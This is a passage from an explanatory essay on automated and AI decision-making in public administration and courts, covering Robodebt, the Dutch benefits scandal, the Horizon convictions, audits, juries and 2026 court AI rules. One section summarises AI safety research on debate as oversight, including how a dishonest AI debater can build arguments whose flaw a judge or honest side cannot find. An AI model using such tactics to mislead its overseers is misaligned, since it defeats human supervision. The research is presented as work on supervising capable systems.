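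The model selected people for scrutiny, but a human-made all-or-nothing rule ruined them. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held for years that the law required the rule. Lower courts mostly followed, even when judges thought the result harsh. In March 2017, the same month as Carney's ruling, a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that the agency had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but managers set the advice aside.

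In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the authority could take a parent's circumstances into account, although the statute had not changed. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month.

In 2021 a working group of district court judges concluded that their courts had followed the strict reading for too long and had not given parents the protection they needed. The Council of State, in its own review that November, also accepted that it should have abandoned it sooner. Its judges had believed that parliament wanted strictness, and they valued consistency between cases.

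These judges were independent and had the authority to stop the injustice, but for years they were as formalist as the models in Posner and Saran's experiments. They had the chance to show mercy in case after case and decided that the law forbade it. Their record is a problem for the argument that we should keep human adjudicators for the sake of mercy.

### Is a shared fault easier to fix?

One advantage of software errors is that they can be corrected together. If one line of code causes 10,000 mistakes, a programmer can correct it and run the files again, whereas finding the same number made by 500 case managers, at 20 each, would mean rereading every file. Robodebt partly bears this out. Once the government had conceded that averaging was unlawful, it could refund or cancel the debts in bulk, including those of people who had never complained. No court ruling could have undone several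 hundred officials' separate misjudgements in this way.

But the advantage depends on good records. Carney explains that the department had not labelled its Robodebt cases, so to count how many had reached the tribunal, staff had to search the files by hand for people whose recorded earnings were suspiciously steady.

Appeals are also less effective when errors accumulate quickly. Officials had raised about 20,000 debts a year by hand, whereas Robodebt at one point raised 20,000 a week. That must have been a peak, because at that pace the scheme would have passed its eventual total in less than a year. Even so, a fault that takes three years to fix does much more damage when debts are raised that fast, and repayment does not undo all of it. The latest Robodebt settlement includes a category for people who suffered psychiatric illness after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close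 to them.

More importantly, government lawyers had pointed out the fault before Robodebt began, so the delay was not in finding it. The scheme continued because the people who knew about the fault could not stop it, and that power lay with people who had reasons not to use it.

A language model's faults may also be harder to fix than an error in a line of code. An engineer who rewrites the model's instructions to stop it misreading the rule about walking 200 metres may change its answers on other points. The department would need to test the new version on past claims before rerunning those that were wrongly decided.

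### Making one ruling count for everyone

In the invented example, a binding ruling on a shared fault would raise the number of corrected decisions from 350 to as many as 10,000. It would correct far fewer scattered human errors, so precedent becomes more valuable when software makes the decisions. In Britain, a First-tier Tribunal ruling in Reid's favour would settle only her case, but an Upper Tribunal decision on a point of law binds the department and the panels below. Even then, the *Social Security Act* generally stops other claimants from using a new ruling to recover money for the period before it.

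Australia has replaced its tribunal, and Kyrou, a judge, describes how the new one's rules should prevent another Robodebt. The tribunal's president can send an important case to a senior panel. Other members must take the panel's decision into account in similar cases but are not strictly bound by it. The tribunal must publish rulings with significant conclusions of law, can compel a department to attend, and must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou thinks these powers would probably have exposed Robodebt in 2017. A department could still settle a case that threatened it before the panel ruled, as happened with Masterton, but even then the president could alert ministers and a separate review council.

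Carney is less confident. In 2024 a senior panel found that the department had allocated a claimant's earnings to the wrong fortnights, and the department paused recovery of the affected debts. The tribunal's president referred the problem to the review council, which declined to hold an inquiry. The tribunal had finished more than 4,300 social security cases by the end of June 2025, but had published only 104 such decisions by the end of July. It also failed to detect that another automated system was unlawfully cancelling unemployment payments.

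Carney also asks what would happen if a scheme were just like Robodebt but lawful. A court could end Robodebt because its income averaging broke the law. If a lawful system got the facts wrong most of the time, a court might have no point of law to rule on, and each victim would have to win their own case. This problem is the more likely one for an AI adjudicator that applies the statute well but misreads medical reports.

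The Dutch affair shows another limit. The Council of State's rulings reached everybody, which is exactly why its mistake did so much harm.

Precedent also depends on somebody bringing the first case. Pasquale imagines a state that offers disabled people an extra $20 a month if they let a machine decide when their benefits end and give up any appeal. He thinks courts should refuse to enforce such bargains, because the state owes claimants, among other things, the chance to put their case to a person. Another reason to refuse is that when the same fault affects thousands of people, one person's appeal can protect the rest, so a claimant who sells the right to appeal also gives up something they need.

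### Class actions

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so it can cover more people than individual appeals do. The Robodebt class action began in November 2019, and the government settled it in 2021 for about A$112 million. The royal commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

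In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, on top of the first. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 claimants registered. That is less than a third of the 433,000 people in the judge's count, though some of the others would not have qualified. Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments will be made from October 2026 to March 2027, and individually assessed payments will start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

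Class actions work well for recovering money but not for stopping a scheme early. They may deter the next scheme if ministers expect the government to have to pay while they are still in office. Their results also depend on what the government discloses. The first settlement would probably have been larger if the claimants' lawyers had seen the documents.

### Putting the whole system on trial

In the *Psyche* essay, Huq proposes a different kind of appeal. It would examine whether the system as a whole makes too many errors, which groups suffer from them, and whether its designers can justify their choices against the best technology available. Whether the system was right about one person would be secondary. Huq would rather have compulsory audits or an ombudsman enforce this than lawsuits, because the people who complain are not a representative sample of those the system has wronged.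 When exam boards replaced cancelled exams with predicted grades in 2020, for example, richer families were better placed to challenge a low prediction. If some of them won undeserved increases, appeals would have made the results less accurate and less fair.

Random audits suit this purpose because they do not depend on anyone complaining. In Michigan, 20 of the automated fraud findings chosen at random would have included about 17 false ones. Even if a system is wrong only 10% of the time, the chance that a random sample of 50 decisions contains no errors is

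0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. Small errors need far larger samples, but a disaster on the scale of MiDAS would show up within a week.

But the auditor must have better evidence than the machine. Someone who checked Robodebt using only the tax office's totals would have found that the software had divided them correctly. To find the mistake, they would have had to look at payslips or ask why a person with no job was supposedly earning A$500 a fortnight. Individual appeals are good at exposing such mistakes because claimants bring facts that the agency doesn't have. An audit of PIP decisions would therefore have to include interviews with some claimants.

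Audit findings also need to lead to action. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness, and that agencies make their algorithms available to independent experts. It did not recommend giving the body power to switch a system off. Tribunal members, government lawyers and journalists had already criticised Robodebt, and another critical report might not have stopped it.

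In *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, Sheehy and Ng propose an audit body and a rule that a computer could approve a claim alone, but a human would have to review every refusal. Claimants would also get an advocate by default. This would spare people like Reid from having to start an appeal while ill. It would also slow down the decisions that can do the most harm. Robodebt raised 20,000 debts a week, as many as officials had previously handled in a year, and officials would have had to review them all. But the reviewers would face the same difficulties as any other human in the loop, and the 44% error rate in Michigan suggests that staff can make many serious mistakes when they work with a faulty system.

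### Automatic suspension

Another possibility is a rule that suspends a system when tribunals overturn its decisions unusually often. The tribunal rejected or questioned averaging in 79% of the rulings Kyrou counts, but none of the three agencies had a rule requiring it to suspend a system after such results. Australia's new law gives a department three months to report what it has done about a systemic problem referred to the review council, but Carney points out that nothing guarantees the department will fix the problem.

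Suspending any system that loses more than half of its appeals would shut down PIP permanently, so a better trigger would be a rise in the share of decisions overturned. If a tribunal normally overturns 65% of the decisions it hears, as Reid's does, it will overturn 80 or more out of 100 by chance only about once in a thousand batches, so that result would be a good reason to stop and investigate. The count would also have to include cases that the agency conceded before a hearing. Otherwise the agency could keep the rate down by conceding to everyone who was likely to win.

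The rule is easier to apply to debt collection than to benefit refusals. Pausing debt collection mainly delays payment, because people who really owe money can pay later. If an agency pauses refusals, it must either pay every claimant or find enough officials to decide the claims by hand. An agency that dismissed those officials when it bought the software might have no safe way to turn it off.

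## Could a jury or citizens' panel oversee an AI adjudicator?

If a run of successful appeals suspends an agency's software, someone has to decide when it can restart. The agency has money and reputations at stake. In Australia, even the tribunal members who ruled against Robodebt depended on the government for reappointment. Citizens drawn at random have neither conflict of interest, and they could help oversee an AI adjudicator in at least four ways.

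### Four designs

| Design | Who takes part | What they see | What they can do | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury rehearing | Jurors drawn at random for one case | The evidence, presented afresh by both sides | Replace the first decision | For some US penalties first set by human officials |
| Lay co-signer | One citizen, beside the professional who signs | The file and the machine's draft | Refuse to sign, which sends the case to a full hearing | Only an idea; mixed courts are the nearest relative |
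| Audit panel | About a dozen citizens drawn at random for a short term | A random sample of finished cases | Publish what they find or, in a stronger version, suspend the system | Only an idea |
| Rule-setting jury | About 20 residents | Expert briefings and imagined cases, before the system goes live | Recommend rules and limits | Yes, but only to give advice |

Suppose a machine drafts a refusal of Anna Reid's PIP claim. A lay co-signer would read the draft with the case manager, and either of them could stop it. If they both signed, a jury rehearing would let Reid put her case to twelve jurors who didn't have to defer to the draft. An audit panel would probably never see her file, but it might notice that the machine was refusing nearly everyone with arthritis. A rule-setting jury would have finished its work long before she applied, perhaps after recommending that the machine never refuse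 anyone based on a single medical report.

A lay co-signer is the easiest check to add to an existing office, but probably the weakest. Lay judges in Germany rarely change a verdict, and a co-signer would have to challenge both a professional and a fluent AI draft.

### The American route to a jury

In 2014 a judge employed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, found that fund manager George Jarkesy had misled investors. The commission, which had also brought the case, later fined him and his firm $300,000. An ordinary court could review the fine, but it had to accept the commission's findings of fact if enough evidence supported them.

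The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", broadly the lawsuits that English courts of law used to hear. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this right covered Jarkesy, whom the SEC had fined for securities fraud. The Court's main reason was that the fine was meant to punish him, and traditionally only a court of law could impose such a penalty. It added that securities fraud closely resembles the old common-law claim of fraud.

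No machine was involved, but the reasoning depends on the claim and the penalty, not on who made the first decision. An agency presumably couldn't avoid the same result by replacing its in-house judge with an AI adjudicator.

The ruling has a large exception for "public rights", matters that Congress may leave to an agency without a jury. They include public benefits, immigration and tax collection, which are some of the areas where automated decisions affect the most people. An American in Reid's position would get no jury. Before the Supreme Court ruled, *Substantial Defects* (Kerkhoff and Dunford, 2023) argued for a jury right in cases like Jarkesy's but accepted that it would not extend to Social Security hearings.

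The Seventh Amendment also does not bind the states. Michigan's MiDAS was a state system for a public benefit, so *Jarkesy* would probably not have helped MiDAS's victims.

A second case shows how a jury rehearing could work. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined several phone companies, including AT&T (about $57 million), for how they had handled customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a fined company can pay and appeal to judges, who will defer to the agency on the facts. Or it can do nothing, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue. If the Department sues, a jury considers the whole case afresh. Until the government wins, the fine earns no interest and the agency may not hold it against the company.

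In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld this procedure 8–1. It held that an agency may make the first findings without a jury, as long as those findings bind nobody until a jury has had the chance to decide the case for itself. According to one brief in the case, at least eleven other federal statutes have similar procedures.

An AI system could issue the first order under the same arrangement. This is attractive because the government has to start the case. Under the FCC's procedure, a person who does nothing keeps the money unless the government persuades a jury, whereas people who received a Robodebt demand had to prove the computer wrong and lost if they did nothing.

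But people may pay anyway. AT&T and the other companies paid their fines, and Justice Thomas, who dissented, thought they did so because they believed in good faith that they had to. If companies with large legal departments could make that mistake, a benefit claimant who received an official letter probably would too. The letter would need to state in large type that she owed nothing yet.

The companies also complained that waiting for a trial meant defying their own regulator. The Court replied that criminal defendants also face hard choices when they give up a jury trial by pleading guilty. That is true, but the comparison is not very reassuring, because guilty pleas have largely replaced jury trials in America.

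### What citizens' juries have done with AI

A citizens' jury has little in common with a trial jury except that both are made up of ordinary people. In a citizens' jury, a small cross-section of the public hears from experts, discusses a policy question and makes recommendations, but doesn't decide individual cases.

In February 2019 two such juries met in Coventry and Manchester to consider how much an AI system should have to explain. Britain's data protection regulator and a health research centre commissioned them. According to the Jefferson Center, an American organisation that helped design them, each had 18 members and lasted five days. The jurors heard from experts, including two who argued opposite sides, and then considered four imagined systems. Two were medical, one shortlisted job applicants, and one decided whether to charge a person with a minor offence or offer a rehabilitation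 programme.

Sabine van der Veer and colleagues published the results in 2021. For the medical systems, the jurors put accuracy ahead of explanation. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy. The distinction is sensible, because a stroke patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, whereas someone facing a charge may need the reasons in order to contest it. The jurors could handle a trade-off between values after a few days' teaching, but nobody asked them to find an error in a real decision, which is a different skill.

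The organisers recruited jurors through radio, newspaper and job advertisements, so the jurors had all chosen to apply. This self-selection matters less for a body that gives advice than it would for one with power over the government.

A more recent jury in Brussels considered a hypothetical AI system that would decide which households got electricity during a shortage. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes how about 20 residents were paid to attend three eight-hour weekend sessions. They ranked types of household, wrote conditions for using the system, and wrote stories about life under it, which an image generator illustrated.

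Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped to run the jury, acknowledge its faults. Many residents dropped out. The organisers had to choose what to put in the information pack, and their choice was somewhat arbitrary. Most importantly, their method lets jurors discuss only how to introduce a technology well, not whether to introduce it at all. A rule-setting jury that cannot reject a technology is a form of consultation, and a department could use it to make a system look acceptable, much as it could use an official who clicks "approve".

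### Online juries

Social media companies are a useful testing ground because they decide huge numbers of small disputes about whether a post should stay up. In *Digital Juries* (2020), Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang built two versions of an online jury for these disputes, one in which jurors voted without discussion and one in which they deliberated first. Participants thought the juries were fairer than the platforms' usual methods, but disagreed about whether a jury's decision should be binding or only advisory.

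In 2022, Christina Pan and colleagues found less enthusiasm among people who had not served. They showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions, randomly attributing each to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated the expert panel as more legitimate than either the juries or the algorithm. Whether they agreed with a decision mattered more to their ratings than who had supposedly made it.

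Serving on a jury may persuade people that juries are fair, as Tocqueville would have expected, but most claimants will never serve on one, so an agency should not assume that adding citizens will make its refusals more acceptable. Reid would reasonably prefer the doctor on her present tribunal to a juror who knew nothing about arthritis. Citizens' independence and their power to refuse are better reasons for using them. Neither of these experiments tested whether online jurors could tell when a machine was wrong.

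### The Post Office Horizon convictions

The hardest real test of that ability came from Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. From 1999 the British Post Office made its sub-postmasters, who run local branches, use it. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing when it was not. The Post Office, which could bring its own prosecutions, treated the apparent shortfalls as theft or false accounting.

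The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) estimated that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Other counts differ because they cover different cases. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) lists 944 records of possible convictions in England and Wales, and the Post Office counted 696 convictions in which it may itself have relied on Horizon evidence.

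There seems to be no published count of how many of these people faced a jury. *Here's What You Won't Find in the Post Office Inquiry Report*, an article by the law firm Saunders, says most are believed to have pleaded guilty. The inquiry found that 50 to 60 people, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted. In many of those cases the judge directed the acquittal, though some defendants were acquitted after a trial.

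Juries never saw most of the errors, so they can't be judged by the roughly 5% of defendants who escaped conviction. Suppose that 800 of the roughly 1,055 defendants pleaded guilty. Then 255 contested the charge, and 55 of those, about 22%, escaped conviction. The 800 is an invented figure, and judges were responsible for many of the acquittals, so the rate for juries alone could be much lower. Even at 22%, most innocent people who contested the charge were convicted.

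A jury restrains prosecutors only if defendants think it might believe them, which partly explains the guilty pleas. A sub-postmaster charged with both theft and false accounting could often admit false accounting and probably avoid prison. Whether to do so depended on what a jury would believe, and some defence lawyers were sure it would not believe their clients. The University of Exeter's *Post Office cases cast doubt on the “golden thread” of British justice* reports that one lawyer told a client no twelve people would believe that such a prestigious organisation had "a dodgy computer system". The researchers interviewed 28 victims and relatives, according to the Law Gazette, so we can't tell how common this advice was.

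One jury did hear a serious challenge to Horizon. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £75,000. Her expert witness, a computer scientist, suggested ways the software might have failed, and a Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. Fujitsu had recently documented a bug that affected dozens of branches, but the defence did not know about it. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2021.

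Professional judges did no better with the same information. In 2007 a High Court judge sitting without a jury ruled that Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster who had represented himself, owed the Post Office the money Horizon said was missing. Twelve years later another High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The difference lay in the evidence, since by then 555 claimants had sued together, with expert help and access to Fujitsu's own records of known errors. The affair therefore gives little support for replacing juries with judges, and is a good reason not to rely on either when one side holds all the records.

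### What the courts presumed about computers

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records had to show that it had been working properly, or at least that any fault had not affected the records. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that Parliament repealed this rule on the advice of the Law Commission, an official law reform body. Courts now presume that a computer was working correctly unless somebody produces evidence that it may not have been. If the defence does so, the prosecution must prove that the computer was working correctly.

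The defence needs only some evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, but Misra could not get that evidence because Fujitsu and the Post Office had it.

It is unclear how much the presumption mattered in practice. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the Post Office Scandal website, says its author knows of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone cited the presumption. The UK government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Blaming the presumption is largely compatible with blaming those failures. If courts had required proof that Horizon worked, the Post Office would have had to open its error records or drop the case. Full disclosure would have had much the same effect whatever the courts presumed.

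Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records an attempt in the House of Lords to end the presumption. Its sponsor withdrew it in March after the minister indicated that she preferred to deal with the problem through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot said the minister had told him that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests. He added that criminal courts in both countries had continued to function.

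Horizon also shows a weakness in the idea of convicting people only when a machine and a jury both find them guilty. If the jury's main evidence is the machine's output, the jury will tend to repeat the machine's mistakes and add little protection. Jurors need some evidence that did not come from the machine, as well as access to its logs and error reports.

### Can lay people judge a system that knows more than they do?

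Jurors could have understood Horizon's faults if someone had shown them the records. An AI adjudicator that knows more law than its jurors might make mistakes they could not understand even with the whole file. AI safety researchers have studied a similar problem, because people will need to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a less capable judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one system says that Reid's 60-page file justifies a refusal. Its opponent chooses the weakest step in the argument, perhaps the claim that she walks to the shops every day. They argue about that step until the dispute depends on one sentence in a medical report,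 which the judge can read.

Some mathematics supports this hope. A judge with limited time who can only check a written proof from one adviser can settle questions in a class called NP. The same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, which researchers believe is a much larger class, by listening to two perfect debaters. But real debaters aren't perfect, so the method has to be tested.

Early results were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people difficult questions about a long text, with too little time to read it all, and found that showing them short written arguments for opposing answers did not help.

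Longer debates with better debaters helped judges find the right answer. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people who had read a story argue about it before judges who had not. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, on questions where guessing would give 50%. Training the models to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, apparently because it helped the honest side more.

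These are good results, but a two-sided debate about a story is easier to judge than most legal disputes, because the answer was in the text and, in Khan's experiment, the software marked which quotations were genuine. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task. It also beat the judge working alone when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

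Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to a jury's, in which people arrive with opinions. Participants judged claims about Covid-19 after hearing either a debate between AI advisers or a single AI adviser. They were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and about 5 for sceptics.

Adversarial trials rest on the same hope, and Horizon shows how it can fail. In the experiments, the two debaters were equally skilled and had read the same text, but Misra's lawyers did not know what Fujitsu knew. A debate about Reid's claim would be fair only if her side had a model as good as the department's, with the same access to the system's records and past decisions. Even then, the documents may not show how far she can walk.

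A trial also has a burden of proof, whereas the judges in these experiments only had to choose the likelier answer. If jurors heard two excellent machines argue and were still unsure whether Reid had lied, they would have to acquit her. This is an advantage of the legal version, because a dishonest debater may find it easier to confuse people than to convince them. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a debater can build an argument so long that both sides know it contains a flaw but the honest side can't find it. With a burden of proof, that tactic would work much better for the defence than for the prosecution.

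There is most reason to add an opponent when the machine is persuasive. Michael's team found signs that as advisers became more skilled, judges did worse with a single adviser but better with two debaters. A lay co-signer who reads only the machine's draft is like a judge with a single adviser. An inexpensive improvement would be to have a second model write the best case for the claimant and show the co-signer both drafts side by side.

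### Jurors who ask a chatbot

English jurors commit a crime if they research their case during the trial, and asking a chatbot about it would presumably count as research. The ban will be hard to enforce, and a juror baffled by software evidence will be tempted to break it. The ban may also seem perverse, because the chatbot might well interpret the evidence better than the juror.

Suppose, with invented figures, that eleven panel members decide by majority and that each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 92% of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel out. Now suppose they all ask the same chatbot, which is right 85% of the time, and follow its answer. Each member is now more accurate, but the majority is right only 85% of the time, down from about 92%.

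Real jurors hear the same witnesses, so their errors are never independent, and a sufficiently good chatbot would outperform the panel anyway. But if a chatbot the jurors consult runs on the same model as the AI adjudicator, the panel may add nothing. It would be better to let jurors question an AI system in open court, where both sides could hear and challenge the answers.

### What would it cost?

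Claimants appealed against about 50,000 PIP decisions a year between 2021 and 2025. If a jury of twelve spent half a day on each appeal, jurors would serve a total of 300,000 days a year. The appeals would also need judges and courtrooms, and England already has too few of both for its criminal trials. Law360's *Gov't Keeps Judge-Only Trials For Complex Fraud Cases* reports that ministers are keeping their plan for judge-only trials of complex fraud partly because of the burden on jurors. Computer records are likely to matter a great deal in those trials.

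Jury rehearings therefore make sense only for serious accusations, such as fraud, where there are fewer cases and the state is punishing someone. Even there, an agency that raised 20,000 debts a week could take only a small fraction of them to a jury. With a rule like the FCC's, most of the debts would go unpaid. That would have been the right result in the case of Robodebt, though the agency would call it a breakdown.

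An audit panel would take far less of people's time. Twelve people sitting for one week a month would use 720 person-days a year. Working in threes, six hours a day, at an hour per file, they could read 120 files a month. A sample of that size would measure a 10% error rate to within about 5 percentage points, provided the panel could recognise the errors. They would need a legal adviser, a checklist and the chance to talk to some of the claimants. Law students with a checklist did fairly well in Los Angeles, but nobody seems to have tried the same experiment with ordinary citizens.

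### The power to refuse

Defenders of juries can answer that a jury's value does not depend on its legal accuracy. The Ponting jury was not valued for its skill in reading the Official Secrets Act. A panel of citizens may understand much less law than an AI adjudicator and still recognise that it is wrong to cut off people who are in hospital, or that a minister is using the system against opponents.

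This is a good reply, but a jury can use its power to refuse only if it knows there is something to refuse. Every jury in a Horizon trial had that power, yet most of the jurors presumably thought the defendant was an ordinary thief.

The juries that acquitted sub-postmasters gave no reasons and then disbanded, so they could not warn later juries, and the prosecutions continued. Saunders reports that one sub-postmaster, Maureen McKelvey, was persuaded not to criticise Horizon even after her acquittal. The tribunal rulings against Robodebt similarly failed to inform later cases. A trial jury has full authority over its own case but sees almost nothing of the others, which is a serious handicap when a machine repeats the same mistake in all of them.

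An audit panel, by contrast, can see patterns across cases but can't act on them unless the law gives it that power. The most promising design would probably combine the two. If the panel found a serious fault, it could stop the system from issuing any more refusals or debts until the agency had satisfied an independent court. Random selection would prevent the government from choosing the panel's members or the files they review. A suspension would protect people whose cases came later, but it would come too late for those whose files were in the sample.

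A panel with this power would sometimes stop a system that was working well, and some panels would be prejudiced. The Swedish lay judges whose politics affected convictions illustrate the risk of prejudice. If the panel could only block refusals and debts, it could not take anything away from a claimant it disliked. It could still ignore a fault that mostly harmed an unpopular minority, so the agency should have to publish the panel's error counts for each group of claimants, including faults the panel chose to leave alone.

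## What does the law now require?

No country seems to have given a citizens' panel the power to suspend an AI adjudicator. Lawmakers have mostly relied on a single judge or official instead. Some rules reserve the decision for that person, while others let the machine decide and allow the claimant to ask for a human afterwards. The rules also differ in how they treat an official who approves whatever the machine produces.

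### Decisions reserved for judges

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) allows AI to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to Scottish Legal News, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The main duty is that every AI output must be "reviewed, verified and approved by the responsible judicial office holder" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). These rules cover the tribunal that would hear Anna Reid's appeal, but not the department that refused her claim.

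Judges will find the duty hard to carry out literally. The courts have been piloting AI on tasks such as summarising documents and building chronologies. If a judge has AI summarise Reid's 60-page file, the judge can fully verify the summary only by reading the file, which would cancel most of the time saved. A quicker check could miss an omission, such as her account of a bad day. The judiciary is aware of the problem, since the pilots looked at how much checking people need to do.

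A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI will assess each tool before judges may use it, but nobody routinely checks whether a judge verified a particular output. *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) quotes the lead judge on the "personal responsibility" that judges have for everything produced in their name. In practice, the losing party has to notice any mistake and appeal.

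India has proposed much more detailed rules. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) would make AI "strictly subservient to human judgment and judicial authority" in every court and tribunal. The regulations were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi news outlet Jagran.

The draft bans some uses outright. No court could reach a judgment or finding of fact based solely on AI output, and no authority could relax that ban. Courts also could not use AI to score anyone's risk of reoffending or missing a hearing, or to judge whether a witness is credible. In Angelova and colleagues' study, most of the American judges did worse than the algorithm, so the ban on risk scores might make bail decisions less accurate if Indian judges are similar. The ban on using AI to judge credibility is easier to defend, because nobody seems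 to have shown that a model can tell which witnesses are lying.

The draft defines a human in the loop as "mandatory human review, supervision and verification". But another clause lets the responsible officer, "for reasons to be recorded in writing, dispense with the requirement of verification". The absolute bans presumably prevent a judge from using this exception to sign an unread judgment. The exception might still allow an unverified summary of the evidence, and a misleading summary can do nearly as much harm.

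If a court broke one of the bans, a committee of judges would investigate and could suspend the system. The draft requires every breach to be reported immediately, but the clause doesn't specify who must report it, and a judge who relied too heavily on a machine is unlikely to report their own breach.

The 2022 opinion of China's Supreme People's Court bars AI from ruling in a judge's place. It treats AI output only as a reference and lets users stop using the system at any time. But it also encourages software that warns when a judgment departs from those in similar cases. If court managers see those warnings, a judge who is free to ignore the software may still find it safer to follow it.

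American courts rely more on guidance. The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 advises judges not to delegate core functions such as deciding cases, and to verify AI output independently. California required every state court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by December 2025. Its binding rule covers court staff and judges doing administrative work, but only an advisory standard applies when judges are deciding cases.

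Wisconsin has a firmer rule for risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court let judges see COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided the score did not determine the sentence and the judge exercised independent judgment. Reports containing a score must also carry written warnings about its limits. The evidence Green collected suggests that warnings do little to prevent automation bias, and a judge can easily write that a score made no difference.

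### An arbitration award with no human author

Private arbitrators don't exercise the state's judicial power, but Evans (2026) argues in *The Silicon Arbiter* that US courts could not enforce a machine's award under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, even if two companies had agreed to use the machine. The Act lets the winner of an arbitration turn the award into a court judgment with very little review.

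Evans accepts that the companies can make a binding contract to follow a machine's answer, just as they could agree to toss a coin. But in Evans's view, consent does not turn a coin toss into an arbitration award. Courts read the words of a statute as people understood them when it passed, and in 1925 an "arbitrator" was a person. The Act also lets courts cancel an award for corruption or "evident partiality", and Evans doubts that these ideas make sense for software.

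The distinction matters to the winner. If the builder from the earlier example beat the steel supplier before an ordinary arbitrator, a court would normally confirm the award even if it contained a legal mistake. If a machine had made the award, the builder would have to sue for breach of contract, and the supplier could raise any defence contract law allows. The lawsuit would use up much of the time and money the machine had saved.

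The law professor Imre Szalai takes the opposite view, pointing out that merchants campaigned for the Act because they wanted quick, cheap ways to settle disputes, and that the Act gives parties wide freedom. Evans replies that the Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds for reviewing an award. Evans argues that if they cannot change those grounds, they cannot redefine "arbitrator" either.

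That reply is weaker than it looks, because *Hall Street* concerned what courts may do after an award, not whom the parties may appoint. Old words also often cover new things. A 1925 law about "vehicles" could apply to an electric car, and "arbitrator" might similarly describe a job that a machine can do. Courts could still use the Act's review to cancel a machine's award if one side had obtained it by fraud or the machine had decided something outside the contract. But Evans's prediction is probably better, since the present Supreme Court usually prefers a statute's original meaning to its general purpose.

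Evans also argues that confirming such an award would raise constitutional problems, partly because no mind would have considered the parties' arguments. The objection is weaker where two well-advised companies chose the machine than where an employer wrote it into a job contract. Evans would like Congress to pass a law covering consent, explanations and court review.

The law is clearer in other countries. France's code of civil procedure allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator. In Quebec, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* shows that a court can set aside even a signed award if it infers that the arbitrator delegated the decision. The American Arbitration Association's system avoids Evans's main objection because a human arbitrator approves each award, though a court might one day have to decide how much work the arbitrator must do before approving it.

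### Automation without discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let public authorities fully automate a decision if another law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment" (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), meaning room for judgment that courts will not fully review. A parking fine of a fixed amount could qualify, but a decision about whether to waive the fine for someone rushing to hospital could not.

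This restriction addresses concerns about equity and mercy, because the machine never decides a case in which the law allows either, but it does not address disputed facts. A decision can involve no discretion and still be very easy to get wrong. For example, the question of whether Reid can walk 200 metres has only one correct answer in law, but that answer may be hard to find.

German benefit claims fall under a separate rule, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which allows full automation if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts the claimant provides that the automated process would otherwise miss. That duty would have helped Robodebt's victims, who often had payslips to show that the average was wrong. But the authority initially decides whether a case needs an official, and it has a financial reason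 to decide that few do. A claimant who disagrees must object and then go to a social court.

### A right to human intervention

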